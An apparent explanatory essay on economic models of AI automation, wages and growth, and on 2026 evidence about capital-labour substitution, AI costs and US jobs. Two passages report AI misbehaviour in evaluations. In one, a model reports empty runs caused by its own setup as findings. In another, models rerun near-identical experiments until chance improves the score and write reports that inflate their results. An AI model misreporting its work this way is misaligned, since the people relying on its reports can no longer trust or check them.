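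The model in the technical paper *GATE* (2025) includes a fixed factor such as land and makes rapid expansion expensive. Tasks that machines can't yet do are bottlenecks. AI raises output only by adding labour, not by improving general technology. A single planner, who knows how automation will unfold, chooses investment to give the average household the best path of consumption.

Epoch AI reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough computing power to automate most tasks within two decades. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI does 30 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent a year when AI does somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks.

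Potlogea and Ho then change the model in three ways to slow growth. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth is still 12 per cent a year when AI does 40 per cent of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

The model does poorly on AI investment, the one figure that is easy to check. It implies that the optimal amount to invest in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The changes that make investors more cautious reduce this only to about 15 per cent of output, whereas actual investment in 2026 was almost 1 per cent. Potlogea and Ho think the world may be investing too little, but they accept that investors may see obstacles that the model leaves out, such as the need for robots to do physical work,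 which the model assumes software can do alone. They also call its default prediction of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

*GATE* reports output, consumption and investment but not wages, though its equations have implications for them. A person doing an automated task adds as much output as the digital workers that could replace them, so under full automation the wage would depend on the value of the computing saved, as in Restrepo's model. Better chips and algorithms would multiply digital workers faster than the equipment they use, which would probably lower that value. Average consumption could rise steeply at the same time, but the model can't show who would receive it because it doesn't separate owners from workers.

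### Comparing the simulations

Economists chose the parameters in all these models to fit data from economies in which machines still depend on people. Simulations that start from those data can show how long investment takes to catch up and which assumptions change the result, but the data cannot establish whether the same production function would hold once machines could do everything.

| Simulation | How easily machines replace people | Who saves | Fixed factor | Speed | Result |
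|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Perfectly, but only in automated tasks | Everyone | None | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Wages and output grow about 2% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, 20-year scenario | Perfectly, in the end in every task | Everyone | None | Full automation in 20 years | Wages fall by about two thirds; output grows 18% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual with a fixed factor | Perfectly, but only in automated tasks | Everyone | 10% of income | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Wages peak after 10 years; growth eventually stops |
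| Berg and colleagues, moderate substitution | Elasticity of 2.5 | Owners of capital | None | Robots three times as productive, mostly within 15 years | Wages low for 20 years, then 24% higher; output 71% higher |
| Berg and colleagues, perfect substitution | Perfectly | Owners of capital | None | Robots two thirds more productive, mostly within 15 years | Wages 13% lower for good; output grows without limit |
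| Yango | Elasticity of 2 | Young workers | None | 10% more AI capital | Wages 0.35% higher; output 1.4% higher |
| *GATE* | Perfectly, but only in automated tasks | A planner | Land or resources | Most tasks within two decades | Growth 2 to 20 times the recent average; no wage figures |

In the two runs by Berg and colleagues, the long-run wage depends on whether robots are perfect or only very close substitutes for workers. At an elasticity of 20, the wage should eventually recover, although no worker alive at the start would see it. With perfect substitution it never recovers, because each worker competes directly with robots that investors can keep adding. A measured elasticity of 5 or 10 would therefore be compatible with higher wages in the distant future, but would mean lower pay for at least one working lifetime if robots improved quickly.

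Whether wages recover also depends on who saves. If all saving came out of young people's wages, as in the simulations where automation shrinks the capital stock, lower wages would reduce the investment needed to raise them again.

Fast automation is especially hard on workers when investment responds slowly. Wages collapse after three years in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, while ordinary capital takes 14 years to return to its old level in Berg and colleagues' milder scenario. Workers would need support for most of the years in between, even if their wages were certain to recover.

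## Measurements up to 2026: wages, substitution, resources and machine costs

In Berg and colleagues' simulations, a higher elasticity of substitution can lengthen a fall in wages from 20 years to more than a century. Economists have measured that elasticity many times, and they also have figures for the labour share, resource income and the price of AI. But all these figures come from economies where machines do only part of the work.

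### How easily capital replaces labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average is 0.9, close to the value of one that many growth models assume for convenience. However, researchers are more likely to publish positive and statistically significant results. An imprecise estimate is significant only if it is large, so the least reliable published estimates also tend to be the highest. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5.

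Choices of method explain the rest of the gap between 0.9 and their preferred estimate. Studies that compare countries give higher figures than studies that compare industries, perhaps because countries differ in many other ways. So do studies that look at how firms respond to wages but ignore the cost of capital. The best estimate without these problems is 0.3, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.6.

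An elasticity this low favours models with bottlenecks, such as those of Korinek and Suh or Jones and Tonetti. Yango, like Berg and colleagues, uses far higher elasticities, of 2 or more, but these apply only to AI or robots, not to capital in general.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, cheaper and more plentiful capital should raise the labour share, yet the American labour share has fallen. Gechert and colleagues point out that automation and some other explanations for such a fall do not require a high elasticity. When machines become able to do a new task, firms face a different choice between capital and labour from the one reflected in past data.

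Even a perfect measurement could therefore give no warning of full automation. Trammell and Korinek explain that when capital is plentiful, automating more tasks has the same effect as making people more productive, because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines do a fraction m of them, then

output = 1 ÷ (m² ÷ capital + (1 − m)² ÷ people)

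The table applies this to 100 people and 2,000 units of capital, each unit able to do as much as one person in an automated task. In the last row, output equals capital plus people.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Elasticity between capital and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 873 | 6.9 | 79% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1,389 | 7.7 | 56% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1,980 | 3.9 | 20% | 0.5 |
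| 100% | 2,100 | 1.0 | 5% | Infinite |

An economist would measure an elasticity of 0.5 in each of the first three rows, even though the wage rose and then halved. The elasticity becomes infinite when machines can do about 95 per cent of tasks, because some people then compete directly with machines.

### What a falling labour share does to wages

The American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that such a fall is more likely to raise wages than lower them, because automation also raises output per hour. They prove that under competition and constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work.

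They then fitted a production function to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries. They estimate that the labour share in all twelve is above the level that would maximize wages, so further automation should raise average wages. For the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share (for example, from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income) raises wages by 2.4 per cent. The falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which by their estimate made wage growth about 6 per cent slower.

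This supports models such as Yango's, in which people earn more while receiving a smaller share of income. But the same approach implies that wages eventually fall if the labour share keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of one, which is close to Autor and Kausik's American estimate of 0.92, the formula is

wage = labour share × (capital per hour)^(1 − labour share)

Capital of $180 per hour of work roughly reproduces their American result. The table sets the wage at 100 when the labour share is 60 per cent.

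| Labour share | Wage, with capital counted in dollars | Wage, with capital counted in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 188 | 47 |
| 20% | 266 | 17 |
| 10% | 224 | 7 |
| 1% | 36 | 0.6 |

In the middle column, the wage peaks when the labour share is about a fifth and then falls towards zero. In the last column, it falls from the start, although the economy has the same machines and workers.

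The choice of units should not affect the answer, but it does here because the formula changes the labour share while holding everything else fixed, and what is held fixed depends on the units. Autor and Kausik's full equation has the same weakness, since it also uses the logarithm of capital per hour. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would reverse their American result if their other estimates stayed the same. Trammell objects to Korinek and Suh's simulation for a similar reason, because they too had to choose arbitrarily how automation changes the production function.

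The equation also fits the data loosely. It accounts for 23 per cent of the variation that Autor and Kausik set out to explain in the United States, and 15 per cent elsewhere. They use an approximation that works best when the elasticity is near one, and Gechert and colleagues find that such approximations inflate estimates by about 0.2. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if market power, rather than new technology, caused the labour share to fall, wages would fall too.

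Studies of industrial robots are less encouraging. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American regions and estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by about 0.4 per cent. This fits theories in which displaced workers can't easily move to other jobs. The estimate is weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because people in other regions gain from cheaper goods.

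Partial automation can raise or lower pay depending on which tasks machines take over. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Trammell and Korinek list studies in which AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in coding, customer service, writing and legal analysis, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. Under full automation, machines would take over both the expert and the routine parts of a job, so we can infer little about its effects from these differences.

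### Natural resources

Trammell and Korinek, citing a 2024 study by Eden and Kuruc, report that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that this share is not clearly rising. The low share favours models in which crowding has a mild effect on wages over Hanson's model, in which decreasing returns are equivalent to a fixed factor that earns 23 per cent of income.

Resources' share of income has not clearly risen, which is some evidence that a shortage of them is not yet holding back the world economy. In the earlier example where land is hard to replace, with an elasticity of one half, doubling workers and equipment would raise land's share from 5 to 9.5 per cent. The world economy has more than doubled since the 1980s, so a limit of this kind should have raised resources' share already.

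But the share may have stayed low because farmers raised yields and miners found new deposits, which in the model is like adding land. Supply had decades to keep up with demand, whereas explosive growth would leave only a few years for each doubling of the economy.

If machine workers began to multiply, resources' share of income could be a useful early warning. In the same example, wages have fallen by only 9 per cent when land's share reaches 9.5 per cent. But a worldwide average could miss local shortages. A cluster of data centres might make electricity and land expensive nearby while hardly affecting resources' share of world income.

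### The falling price of AI

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

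The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

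Both estimates are far above the rate in Hanson's model, where the price of computers halves every two years and wages eventually fall with it. But Hanson's price is for a machine that can do everything a person does. For most physical jobs, such a machine also needs a body, and physical technologies have become cheaper much more slowly. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as the price of electricity did in the century before 1973. If they are comparing continuous rates, batteries became about 13 per cent cheaper each year and electricity about 5 per cent.

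Suppose the software for a machine worker costs $50,000 a year and its body $10,000. Each year, the cost of the software falls by a factor of 13, and the cost of the body falls by 13 per cent, the same rate as batteries.

| Year | Software | Body | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $3,800 | $8,700 | $12,500 |
| 2 | $300 | $7,600 | $7,900 |
| 3 | $20 | $6,600 | $6,600 |

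The total falls by nearly 80 per cent in the first year but by only 16 per cent in the third. Cheap AI could therefore quickly lower the ceiling on wages for computer work, while the cost of robots kept the ceiling for physical work much higher. People who lost office jobs might then crowd into physical ones, lowering pay there too.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article comments that real work includes failed attempts and human checking, so its cost probably falls more slowly than the cost of achieving a test score. Another, Nils Lehr, objects that investors are covering AI companies' losses, in which case part of the fall in price comes from a subsidy rather than better technology.

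Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on their organisation's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that human employees have to meet. This is still a failure because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, and it then reported the empty runs as a finding about those models.

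In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page listed a further test of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Their staff now use AI for part of that work. A model that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may be of little use to an employer, while one that meets them all may be very useful, so a period with little effect on jobs does not rule out a rapid change later.

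The number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, might soon reach nearly 2 billion. This is an upper limit from Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and it assumes the agents run on cheap models. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, whereas the human population grows by less than 1 per cent a year. But today's agents are not yet machine workers, because they can't do every part of a person's job.

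### AI systems as researchers

Technology is more likely to stay ahead of a growing machine population if machines can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips.

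Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 per cent after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their reports made the results look more original and successful than they were, so anyone using their research would have to check all of it.

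Newer models did better, but the published paper was probably in their training data, and they still did not fully match it. They had difficulty carrying out the idea even without having to generate it.

For now, this evidence favours economic models in which people remain a bottleneck in research. But it comes from a single task in one field, and Owen and Bye expect that AI models from a year earlier would have done far worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities AI research requires are becoming harder to measure.

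The effect of automating research would also depend on how much extra research improves technology. Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of how fast technology grows in the long run for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort.

| Field | Growth in technology |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 0.33% |
| Whole economy, allowing for a decline in the average researcher's ability | About 0.6% |
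| AI software | More than 1% |
| Computer chips | About 5% |

If machines did all the research in a field where the figure is above 1 per cent, progress could accelerate even if production still needed people. The figures for software and chips therefore favour Davidson and colleagues' model of explosive growth, while those for the whole economy favour slower growth.

The estimates for single fields are probably too high, because they assume that all progress in a field comes from its own researchers. Chip designers, for example, also benefit from advances in materials, optics and software. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information from the wider economy, such as records of how people do their jobs. In that case, more machine researchers would not help much unless the economy also grew.

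Trammell and Korinek calculate that, on a low estimate of the brain's computing power, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. But they assume software as capable and efficient as a brain, and Owen and Bye's results suggest that AI systems still lack some of the abilities a researcher needs.

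### The American labour market in late 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent in November, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. It fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce. The number of jobs declined by 6,000 that month. Hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so real wages fell by about 0.7 per cent.

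A small fall in real wages over one year is consistent with almost any of the models. It could be the start of the long dip in Berg and colleagues' simulations, but ordinary inflation explains it equally well. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The fall is tiny compared with a drop below subsistence, which Barnett gives a 1 in 3 chance of happening by 2045.

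*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and workers they did not replace, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman's model, which estimates the overall effect in affected industries, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026.

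The monthly figures vary widely. In a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman finds that industries using more AI have had weaker job growth and higher unemployment. That is consistent with AI replacing workers, but industries that were already struggling may also have had more reason to adopt AI.

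AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the layoff figure, which is a count of announcements. Yearly American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP.

This boom fits models in which investors respond to better machines by building more of them. For now, that means hiring people to build data centres, but under full automation the same investment could go ahead without human workers.

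Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, so most employers did not yet know how many workers they could replace. Employers that do know may still delay layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs showing that companies have historically waited for recessions to make automation-related layoffs. If they do so again, unemployment could stay low while machines become able to do more jobs, then rise suddenly in the next downturn.
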